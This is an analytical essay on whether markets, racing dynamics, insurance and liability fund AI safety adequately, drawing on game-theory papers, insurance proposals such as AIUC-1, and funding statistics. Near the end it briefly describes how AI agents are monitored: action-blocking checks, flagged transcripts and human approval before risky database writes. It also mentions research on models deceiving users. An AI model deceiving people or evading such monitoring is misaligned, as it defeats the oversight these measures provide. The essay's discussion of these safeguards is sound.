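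The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each additional step ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of an unsafe move, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated odds of another unsafe move were slightly higher with a larger lead.

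All of these patterns come from unplanned analyses, so they need a new experiment to confirm them. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The accidents hurt only the player who caused them.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Some models changed their choices when the researchers described the same rules differently, so the results are very weak evidence of how companies would behave.

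### How much the race adds

If the main problem is that developers don't pay for the harm they cause, making them pay might be enough. If the main problem is the race between them, each developer also needs some assurance that its rivals will slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two. In the paper's scenario, three developers of the most advanced models are approaching AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Faster research brings a developer profits sooner and improves its chance of leading the market, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. If they race, they reach that level of AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would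 take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe.

If nobody could win by being first, the gap between those two probabilities would shrink by more than 90%. But the split depends on which problem Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest to be first accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

In this model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing power reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the developers are still racing. One developer slowing down alone also reduces the risk much less than a common limit would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

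As Gan says, these numbers are illustrations. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes how fast the developers race and sets the strength of the contest to match, so the model can't be evidence that the contest is that strong. The small benefit of extra safety research is partly a result of Gan's assumption that such research has diminishing returns.

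In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. The audits might make each model safer, but they don't reduce what a company gains by being first.

More money can make a race worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In their model, when the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster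 depends on the size of the market. Dividing the same resources among more firms makes things worse because each firm shifts towards speed.

### When restraint pays

Competition presumably doesn't always lead to a race like this, since drug companies compete and still run trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for those companies. On that view, AI safety is underfunded because the industry is young, and the problem could shrink as those pressures grow.

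They also point out that firms in a trap have a reason to get out of it. A firm is more willing to show restraint when it trusts its rival to do the same, when both would gain a lot from restraint or lose a lot without it, and when it would gain little by cheating and lose little if its rival cheated.

In the round without a prize, a firm's best choice can depend on whether it trusts its rival to be safe. If *p* is 0.65 instead of 0.55, a firm with a safe rival gets 1 by being safe and only 0.84 by being unsafe. With an unsafe rival, it gets 0.6 by being safe and 0.7 by being unsafe. It should therefore be safe if it thinks there is at least a 38% chance that its rival will be. A public commitment or an outside inspection could then be enough to keep both firms safe.

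At 0.55, trust alone doesn't help, because a firm does better by being unsafe when its rival is safe. A penalty of 0.1 on every unsafe firm would remove that advantage, but each firm would still need to be about 91% sure that the other would choose safety before doing so itself. With a penalty above 0.3, each would choose safety whatever the other did.

Firms can penalise each other to some extent, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. Han and colleagues found that such penalties can work, although they slow down the firm that imposes them and can hold back useful work when the risks are low. Askell and colleagues compare two attempts at self-regulation. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has done better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can punish companies.

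Teams might also take more care if the winner shared its gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by having teams pledge to give part of any enormous profit to good causes if they win. Suppose two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 each pledge half, and value the donations half as much as money they keep. Losing now hurts less, so they take more care, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.375, even after the donation. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the pledge against a company that had just become extraordinarily powerful.

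Being first may also be worth less than it is in the race models. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in sales to businesses despite releasing Claude later, but one company's recovery is weak evidence about a race in which the winner might use its AI to build the next AI.

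Fear of a shared disaster might restrain companies too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. They assume that safety research advances at a steady pace, and that both firms risk losing all their future profits whenever the leading model gets ahead of it. Each firm can see and respond to what the other does. If the risk is high enough, the firms can't settle into an endless race, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At low risk they race, and at moderate risk they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

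"Low" means low compared with the profits at stake. Suppose that racing would increase both firms' profits by 10% a year, while holding back to the pace of safety research would increase them by 5%. If the risk of disaster is constant, racing forever is worth more to the firms than holding back forever as long as that risk is below 5% a year. Even two firms that trusted each other completely would accept a 4% annual risk of disaster, because they count only their own lost profits.

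Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. AI developers watch each other closely and adjust their plans, so openness about capabilities is probably more helpful than the older model implies.

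People who expect customers to pay for safety disagree with this argument mostly about how much faster unsafe firms are and who bears the harm. If unsafe firms in the worked round were no faster than safe ones, the trap would disappear at every value of *p*. At *p* = 0.55, a firm would get 1 by being safe and 0.9 by being unsafe, whatever its rival did. Competition could then make firms safer, as it does in Tsoy's model.

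Both sides could be right about different markets. An airline gains little by launching its chatbot a month before a rival, and it pays for many of the chatbot's mistakes. The company that developed the underlying model may gain a lot from a month's lead and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Selling to the airline gives the developer a reason to prevent bad advice about refunds, but not to delay its next model.

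## The case that insurance and liability can make the market work

Advocates of insurance mostly agree that buyers won't pay to protect strangers. They think courts can change this by making firms pay for the harm they cause, and that insurers, who would cover those losses, will then insist on safer systems. An insurer has its own money at stake and can rewrite its terms every year, faster than most legislatures can act.

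### From a lawsuit to a safeguard

Suppose a company uses an AI agent that has a 10% chance each year of causing $1 million of external harm. A safeguard costing $20,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $50,000 of expected harm.

1. Without liability, the company loses nothing when strangers are hurt, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.
2. A court makes the company liable. It now expects to lose $100,000 a year, and the safeguard would save it $50,000.
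3. The company doesn't want to risk a $1 million bill, so it pays an insurer $110,000 a year to take on the risk.
4. The insurer inspects the agent and offers to lower the premium to $60,000 if the company installs the safeguard. The company accepts, because it saves $50,000 and spends $20,000.

Insurance gives the company a financial reason to install the safeguard only if the insurer inspects the company and sets the premium by what it finds. If the insurer charges $110,000 whatever the company does, that reason disappears, because the insurer now pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can make insurance worse than liability alone. Even a perfect insurer only restores the incentive the company had before it bought the policy.

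So it isn't obvious why insurance should make anyone safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, answers that it can do so only where something has already weakened a firm's incentives and the insurer is in a better position. (Trout works at AIUC, the start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, though AIUC did not pay for the research.)

Bankruptcy is the standard example, because it limits how much a company can lose. Suppose a company worth $500 million has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it would pay at most $2.5 million a year for a safeguard that halves the risk. An insurer covering the full $2 billion would charge at least $20 million a year, and could cut the premium by $10 million if the company adopted the safeguard. But the company wouldn't voluntarily pay $20 million to avoid an expected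 loss of $5 million, so the law would have to require it to buy the policy.

Trout lists other weaknesses that an insurer might correct. Founders may be overconfident, companies may be racing for market share, and safety research may help rivals as much as the company that pays for it. An insurer that covers the whole industry gains from such research whichever company uses it.

Trout expects insurance to add the least when a firm harms its own customers, because the firm already loses sales and damages its reputation. If so, insurance is most useful for the external harm that Tsoy's model of deployers leaves out.

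Liability insurers can also save money without preventing any harm, by helping clients avoid blame, for example by advising them not to keep records that would show carelessness. Trout considers this the worst way for the idea to fail and says it has happened in cyber insurance. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, would leave less to argue about in court. Under the more usual negligence rule, courts tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep the common standard low.

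### Fires, car crashes and anaesthetics

Supporters of this approach have some good historical examples, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) starts with electricity. In 1894, property insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Insurers and retailers came to expect its mark, and building codes later required certified equipment. In 1996 the laboratory published a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the American electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Homes and appliances changed in many other ways over those years, so not all of the decline can be attributed to the device.

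Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, regulators then find it easier to raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of that improvement to the institute's ratings.

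Anaesthesia is the closest match to the four steps above. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims to find out what was killing patients. They turned the findings into recommended practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them got 15–25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Medicine was improving anyway, but in this case at least, the links from claims data to discount to changed practice are clear.

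Insurers had to cooperate in all three efforts, because a single insurer would have paid for research that its competitors could use. Public authorities also helped by turning private standards for electricity and cars into law.

AI agents change much faster than cars. Trout and colleagues estimate that it takes about eight months to develop an AI system, deploy it and learn from its use, compared with about ten years for a car. Insurers could therefore learn faster, but what they learn will also go out of date faster, and they may base premiums on last year's claims for a product that nobody uses any more.

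### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is much more similar to AI insurance, and its history is less encouraging. After decades of growth, companies worldwide pay about $16 billion a year for it. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it covers between 1% and 10% of the economy's cyber losses. Even an insured business recovers only 28% of its losses from an average breach.

Insurers were slow to cooperate. Each kept its data on attacks to itself, hoping to price policies better than its rivals, and the major American insurers didn't set up a shared data company until 2021. They were also slow to demand basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. When competition is strong, an insurer that insists on such precautions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues think that earlier minimum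 requirements could have reduced the surge in ransomware that sharply raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. Competition leads insurers to inspect less carefully, much as it leads AI developers to cut corners in the race described in the previous section.

Trout describes the same market more favorably. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, well below the 40–60% that insurers usually aim for. Trout blames the bad years of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which few people foresaw. But the 2017 figures show only that insurers charged enough, not that they prevented attacks. When attacks increase, an insurer can stay profitable by raising premiums, adding exclusions and limiting payouts.

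The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude from this record that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout accepts the difficulty but replies that insurers can demand a precaution without knowing exactly how much it is worth, as they eventually did with multi-factor authentication. Trout also argues that insurers can charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. This second argument is weaker, because a premium based on size encourages a company to do less business with AI without encouraging it to take more care.

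### What ordinary policies cover

Many companies already have some insurance against AI losses without having asked for it. A policy for professional mistakes or cyber incidents may pay when an AI agent causes the loss, because its wording never mentions AI. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims, and that courts usually read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

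Silent cover is probably bad for safety. The company is protected, but the insurer hasn't asked about its AI systems and so can't reward it for making them safer. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed in the Lloyd's of London market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but they don't suggest that insurers have been examining their clients' AI risks closely.

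Insurers have started to write AI exclusions into ordinary policies. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. The insurance-data firm Verisk prepared standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The figure for silent cover suggests that these exclusions had removed only a small part of insurers' exposure by spring 2026.

Insurers' main worry seems to be the size of the worst losses. AIUC compared public records of AI incidents with measures of AI use, and found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The data are noisy and mix very different kinds of harm. Over roughly the same period, the most serious cases went from a chatbot's wrong answer about refunds to lawsuits over deaths.

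When a policy excludes AI losses, the company that uses the AI system bears them itself, so it has more incentive to prevent them. For a large firm, that may be better than silent cover. A small firm may be unable to pay its victims, or may decide not to use AI at all.

The gap has created an opening for start-ups. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, more than 90% of business leaders said they needed cover designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, though people often say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. Armilla's policy for chatbot errors and AIUC's cover for certified agents are two attempts to meet this demand. The new policies tend to have small limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and may exclude large failures at the provider whose model the agent runs on.

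### One company, four jobs

AIUC hopes to do for AI agents what Underwriters Laboratories did for electrical equipment. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. To be certified, a supplier such as Ada must pass an outside audit each year and technical tests every quarter. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

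AIUC-1's requirements are fairly specific. To limit false answers, for example, it requires filters that check whether approved sources support a reply, citations that users can follow, and an evaluation that the agent must pass. Trout and colleagues compare this favourably with broader standards for managing AI. Three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose this conflict and also list AIUC-1's drawbacks, mainly that it is burdensome and keeps changing.

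AIUC-1 applies to companies that build and use agents, and has no requirements for the providers of the underlying models. It could make Ada check its agent's answers more carefully, but it can push OpenAI or Anthropic to train a safer model only by giving Ada a reason to prefer one.

AIUC writes the standard, and also tests, certifies and insures the agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser calls this chain of incentives the most consequential question about the scheme, and cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. No one outside AIUC vouches for the auditors, and AIUC itself accredited the first one, Schellman. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which of its products to submit.

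The founders reply that AIUC itself bears the losses on agents it insures. This is a good but partial answer, and a better one than credit-rating agencies could give before 2008.

AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on its share of the losses. Suppose leniency toward one supplier would earn AIUC $100,000 in extra fees but add a 2% chance of a $10 million claim, for an expected cost of $200,000. If AIUC paid the whole claim, it would expect to lose money by being lenient. If other insurers paid three-quarters of the claim, AIUC's expected cost would fall to $50,000, and leniency would be profitable. If the supplier bought the certificate without the insurance, AIUC would risk only its reputation.

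AIUC's venture investors presumably want it to grow quickly, and fees come in before claims do. Trout observes that insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little to win customers and collect data. For the same reasons, a young insurer could grant certificates too easily.

### What insurance has to earn

A company that sells AI agents might offer to cover its customers' losses because this helps it to win business. The offer has to pay for itself, and Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a simple condition for when it does:

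required rise in the chance of a sale = yearly cost of cover per customer / yearly value of the contract

The cost of the offer includes expected claims, capital held in case of an unusually bad year, and administration. Suppose these come to $8,000, $3,000 and $1,000, or $12,000 in total. On a $100,000 contract, the offer must raise the chance of a sale by more than 12 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it raises the chance from 50% to 58%, the seller would do better without it.

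The formula is rough. If 50 of 100 potential customers would sign without the cover and 62 would sign with it, the 12 extra contracts bring in $1.2 million, exactly what it would cost to cover all 100. But the seller has to cover only the 62 that sign, which costs $744,000, so the formula overstates the rise in sign-ups needed to break even. It also counts the whole value of each contract as profit, which understates the rise needed. If the seller keeps only $40,000 of each contract after its other costs, the 12 extra contracts earn $480,000 and the offer loses money. The seller would then need a rise of about 21 points to break even.

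Xu and colleagues calculate the required rise in sales for three hypothetical sellers. When customers bear 20% of each loss themselves, a start-up selling coding agents needs a rise of about 10 points, a seller of financial agents needs about 34, and a general platform needs 43. They consider anything above 35 points unlikely without a mandate, a shared pool or government support. A deductible and a cap on payouts reduce the required rise to about 20 points for the financial seller and about 26 for the platform. Nobody has measured how much such cover increases sales.

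The condition gives the seller a limited reason to invest in safety. In the $12,000 example, a safeguard that costs $1,000 per customer and halves expected claims would reduce the total to $9,000, so the seller would need a rise of only 9 points. But the claims include only losses that the contract covers, so under this formula an agent that harms strangers costs the seller nothing unless the contract covers that liability.

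Xu and colleagues propose using an agent's trace, the log of what it does, to set a fair premium. In one of their examples, a coding agent has to repair some software and update a company's live database. Six of its ten steps only read files, and the estimated chance of failure stays below 5% during these. It rises to about 6% when the agent edits the code, then to about 23% when the agent is about to overwrite live records without a trial run. An insurer could require the agent to get a person's approval before that step.

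Xu and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 real logs from coding agents. More accurate premiums did not by themselves reduce the losses. Stopping the agent for review when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% and affected about 19% of the jobs. However, they assigned the dollar losses by rule and assumed how much harm a review would prevent, so the 72% is not evidence of what an insurer would achieve.

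Their method also needs an agent with a narrow job and limited permissions, so that the insurer can compare it with other agents. They don't think it can price agents that explore freely or set their own goals, the agents that worry many safety researchers most.

### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If their losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims totaling $10 million, and will rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model and the losses come from a single fault in it. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but each year it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. Xu and colleagues prove that signing up more customers doesn't remove this kind of risk.

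The worry is realistic because three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments. An insurer can protect itself by excluding failures at the provider, but then the only parties paying for the model's faults are those who can't demand changes to it.

Even larger disasters are mostly uninsured already. According to Trout, ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout argues that these are the risks where insurance could do the most good, but that the market won't cover them unless governments intervene.

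Pollution insurance provides some evidence for this. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced the harm from rare and very expensive accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Insurers have more reason to send an engineer when one accident could cost them a very large sum. When firms insure against small, frequent leaks, however, they sometimes become less careful.

Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance. A poor law would require many developers and deployers to carry modest cover, around $100 million each, for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait to see what claims came in. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives, insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive has little reason to challenge its owner, so the requirement would change almost nothing.

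The better law would apply only to the few most advanced developers. Each would need cover of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that it didn't own outright. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and Trout expects few if any to sell much more than $500 million. A law that required $2 billion could therefore halt AI development because nobody would sell the policy.

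To avoid that, Trout proposes that governments encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the developers refused, governments could force the insurance industry to set up a joint pool, which would cost developers more.

Suppose five developers own equal shares of a mutual and one of them causes a $2 billion loss. The other four bear $1.6 billion of it. Each developer therefore has a reason to inspect its rivals and to pay for safety research that all five can use. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who know far more about advanced AI than any insurer does.

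Nuclear power is the main precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators created a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents became much rarer. But those operators mostly served separate regions and weren't racing to invent a new kind of reactor. AI developers might be much less willing to let a competitor's engineers examine their unreleased models.

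The price alone might not change developers' behavior much either. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $2 billion or more, a $2 billion policy would cost it roughly $20 million a year before the insurer's expenses. Even at 10% of the limit, the premium would be $200 million. Anthropic raised about 400 times that when it listed its shares, and a company of that size could easily pay the premium without slowing its AI development. The mutual would have to rely on its power to inspect members and refuse cover. Trout suggests that higher limits would add little, assuming that safety efforts stop increasing with the possible damage once it is large enough.

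Anthropic's growth also weakens the argument from bankruptcy. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly ruin the smaller developers, except possibly Anthropic. A liability of that size now seems much less likely to ruin Anthropic, though a $500 billion disaster still could. Trout had already put more weight on two other reasons, the race between developers and their neglect of shared research, and both still apply.

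Trout and colleagues add a plan for losses beyond what a mutual could pay. They expect private insurers to be able to cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, they propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and then government cover. They also want governments to change liability law so that developers pay for more of the harm they cause to others.

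Most of their plan, though, concerns insuring ordinary business agents. They think companies could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents, agreed on standards and paid for research into failures that spread from one agent to another. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. Each insurer would rather let the others pay for this work, and Trout and colleagues expect most to do so unless reinsurers, industry bodies or governments push them to contribute. Insurers are supposed to correct the underfunding of AI safety, but they have a similar incentive to underfund the work they would need to share.

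Insurance may also become unavailable when people need it most. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers abruptly stopped offering terrorism cover, and major building projects stalled until the American government intervened. Insurers could do the same after a serious AI accident. Government cover arranged in advance would prevent that, but free cover would create moral hazard on a very large scale. Trout has proposed that governments charge developers a premium based on risk, which would require officials to estimate how dangerous each developer is.

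## Whether safety funding grows as AI is deployed

Each of the three views implies a prediction about spending. If customers pay for safety, safety spending should grow roughly in line with AI sales. If competition leaves safety underfunded, most of the money should go to protecting buyers, and work that protects other people should depend on donors and governments. Supporters of insurance expect much the same, at least until courts and insurers change what firms have to pay for.

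Safety funding has risen quickly since 2024, but so has spending on AI itself, and it is unclear whether safety funding has kept up. The evidence on what the money buys fits the second prediction better than the first, with some exceptions.

### Venture funding

Venture funding is the easiest kind to count because start-ups often announce it. According to Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025*, investors put $1.1 billion into safety tech in 2025, up 39% from $792 million in 2024. More than $927 million of the 2025 total went to AI safety, security and assurance. "Market value" in the title refers to investment in start-ups, not sales to customers.

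Paladin invests in this industry and benefits if other people think it is growing. In 2025, it also added fields such as fraud prevention to its survey. Employment at the firms already in the survey grew by only 2% after 2024, and the rest of the job growth came from the added fields. Some of the 39% rise in investment may also come from counting more kinds of company.

A narrower count gives a smaller total but faster growth. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts only publicly disclosed share sales of at least $300,000 by companies whose main business is reducing harm from AI systems. These companies raised about $369 million in 2024 and $626 million in 2025, an increase of 70%. In the first five months of 2026 they raised $439 million, up from $96 million in the same months of 2025.

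New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it also has a reason to describe a growing market. But it names the nine companies that raised money in early 2026 and gives the amounts, which do add up to $439 million. Most of the increase from a year earlier came from two of them, LMArena and Goodfire, which raised $150 million each. Without those two, the total would be $139 million, still 45% more than a year earlier.

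Whether LMArena belongs on the list is also debatable. Its best-known product ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The rankings help companies choose a model but reveal little about whether it is dangerous. Excluding LMArena would reduce the 2026 total by about a third.

Total funding overstates how well the typical start-up did in 2025. The average round rose from about $18 million to $25 million, but the median fell from $18 million to $9 million. A few companies raised large sums while many others raised fairly little.

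Venture funding is also an imperfect measure of safety work. A start-up may take several years to spend $150 million, and some of the money will pay for sales staff. Acquisitions are even harder to interpret. When a large security company buys an AI security start-up, the money goes to the start-up's shareholders, and the number of people testing AI systems may not change. The price is evidence that the buyer expects to find customers, but adding it to venture funding would make the total meaningless. Forecasts of spending on AI governance software are also imperfect, because the firms that publish them often sell the full forecast to companies in that business.

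### The UK forecast

DSIT's figure of £1.01 billion for the UK's AI assurance industry in 2024 is gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy from others. Specialist assurance firms account for only £0.36 billion of it. The rest comes from firms that also do other things, mainly AI developers and consultancies.

The estimate comes from Frontier Economics, a consultancy that DSIT hired, which summarises the work in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. The firm assumed that the market would keep growing about as fast as it had over the previous five years. At that rate, 18% to 19% a year, the market would reach £6.53 billion in 2035.

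In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government used a much higher figure, £18.8 billion by 2035. The yearly growth this requires over eleven years is

(18.8 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. Frontier's summary gives the lower forecast but not this one. The higher figure depends on the country overcoming barriers to widespread AI adoption, and in DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, a statement to Parliament, the minister Feryal Clark described it as what the market "could be worth". It is best read as an optimistic scenario.

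Even the lower forecast may be too high. Young industries often grow quickly because they start from almost nothing. DSIT counted 84 specialist assurance firms in the UK, whereas an earlier government study found 17. An industry can't keep growing that fast for long, so five years of rapid growth are weak evidence of how much it will grow over the next eleven years.

Frontier also estimated that companies might buy between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more assurance a year than they do now. The width of that range mostly reflects how little is known about demand. Frontier gives several reasons for the gap between current and potential spending. Buyers can't easily judge what they are getting, nobody knows how the AI market will develop, firms struggle to coordinate, and some of the benefits of assurance go to people who don't pay for it. The last of these problems is also central to the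 second view.

### Rising totals and falling shares

Safety funding can grow every year and still become a smaller share of what companies spend on AI. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on AI, including $10 million on safety, and safety spending grows by 40% a year while total AI spending grows by 80%. After three years, the company could truthfully announce that it had nearly tripled its safety budget, to $27 million, but safety's share of its AI spending would have fallen from 10% to 4.7%.

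AI assurance in the UK may be shrinking relative to the AI sector. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, the value added by the country's AI sector rose by 103%, from £5.8 billion in 2023 to £11.8 billion in 2024. Revenue rose by 68%. If assurance had grown by 30% that year, the rate needed to reach £18.8 billion, it would have shrunk by more than a third relative to the sector's value added.

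Together, the forecasts for assurance and for the UK AI market also imply that assurance will shrink as a share of the AI business. DSIT repeats a prediction that the UK AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035. Assurance worth £18.8 billion, or roughly $25 billion, would be about 2.5% of that, compared with about 4% of the AI sector's revenue in 2024. However, the trillion-dollar forecast is probably far too high, and the two measures of the AI market may not match exactly.

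The global comparison is more favourable to safety. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports plans for as much as $740 billion in 2026, about 80% more. Funding for the start-ups that New Market Pitch follows would have to reach about $1.13 billion in 2026 to grow as fast. By the end of May, 42% of the way through the year, they had raised 39% of that.

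Investment in safety start-ups grew roughly as fast as the four companies' spending on data centres and other equipment. This result depends on two large funding rounds, and without LMArena the start-ups would have been well behind. Start-up funding is not a share of the companies' capital spending, some of which has nothing to do with AI, so the comparison is useful mainly for growth rates and a rough sense of scale. In 2025, safety start-ups raised about $1.50 for every $1,000 that the four companies spent on capital projects.

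Sales of AI have grown even faster. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, and calls the quarter disappointing. At that rate, Anthropic takes in as much in about three and a half days as the safety start-ups raised in all of 2025 ($626 million).

A falling share isn't necessarily a bad sign. In Tsoy's model, a company whose sales quadruple should only double its spending on safety data. Some safety work also costs the same however many people use AI. If researchers find out why a model deceives its users, the finding is as useful for a billion users as for a million. Monitoring costs more as use grows, because a person or another AI model has to check each new conversation or action.

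Harm matters most in the end, and whether it is growing also depends on how it is measured. In the records that AIUC studied, incidents per unit of use fell while the total number of incidents rose. A company deciding whether to install an AI agent should care about the rate, but people who might be hurt by someone else's agent have more reason to care about the total.

### What the money buys

No single source divides all safety spending by purpose. The $927 million in the first row is Paladin Capital Group's figure for all of AI safety, security and assurance in 2025. The other venture figures come from New Market Pitch and cover January to May 2026. The last column is a judgement about what makes each kind of spending grow.

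| Purpose | Funding that can be traced | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Part of the $927 million for 2025, with no separate figure | Sales of AI, and attacks |
| Monitoring of AI systems and agents | $88 million | Use of agents |
| Compliance and risk management | $41 million | Laws and customers' contract terms |
| Evaluation | $153 million, almost all for LMArena | New models and new uses |
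| Red-teaming | $7 million | New models, and attacks |
| Interpretability and control of model behaviour | $150 million, all for Goodfire | Customers' need to understand or adjust models |
| Research on severe risks | Grants, mostly of tens of millions of dollars over several years | Donors' wealth and priorities |

AI security has the clearest connection to sales. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, interviewed start-up founders during a week of public alarm about AI. The founders mostly saw the danger as a cybersecurity problem, which companies already know how to budget for. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant start-up Town, said continuous security monitoring had not been worth it before but now was.

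Much of that spending protects ordinary computer systems from attackers who use AI, so it is not AI security in the strict sense. It is still a cost that AI has created, and AI companies hope to earn money from it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that find weaknesses in a customer's software. Similar models can help an attacker find the same weaknesses, and the market for defensive tools grows as that threat grows.

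This demand may not last. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that the tools mostly find flaws in older systems, so spending could jump while companies repair them and then decline. Better tools can also reduce spending while improving protection. The AI infrastructure company Modal uses AI models instead of expensive outside consultants for some work, and in a survey of security budgets this would look like a cut.

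Monitoring should grow with the number of actions AI agents take. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's own data, describes one system that checks the actions of the company's internal agents before they happen. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A second system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person.

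Computers do nearly all of this checking, so its cost rises with use but may be small for each action. The amount people review doesn't have to rise. If the agents did ten times as much work and people still read 50 transcripts a week, spending on monitoring would increase, but the share of the work that people reviewed would fall by 90%.

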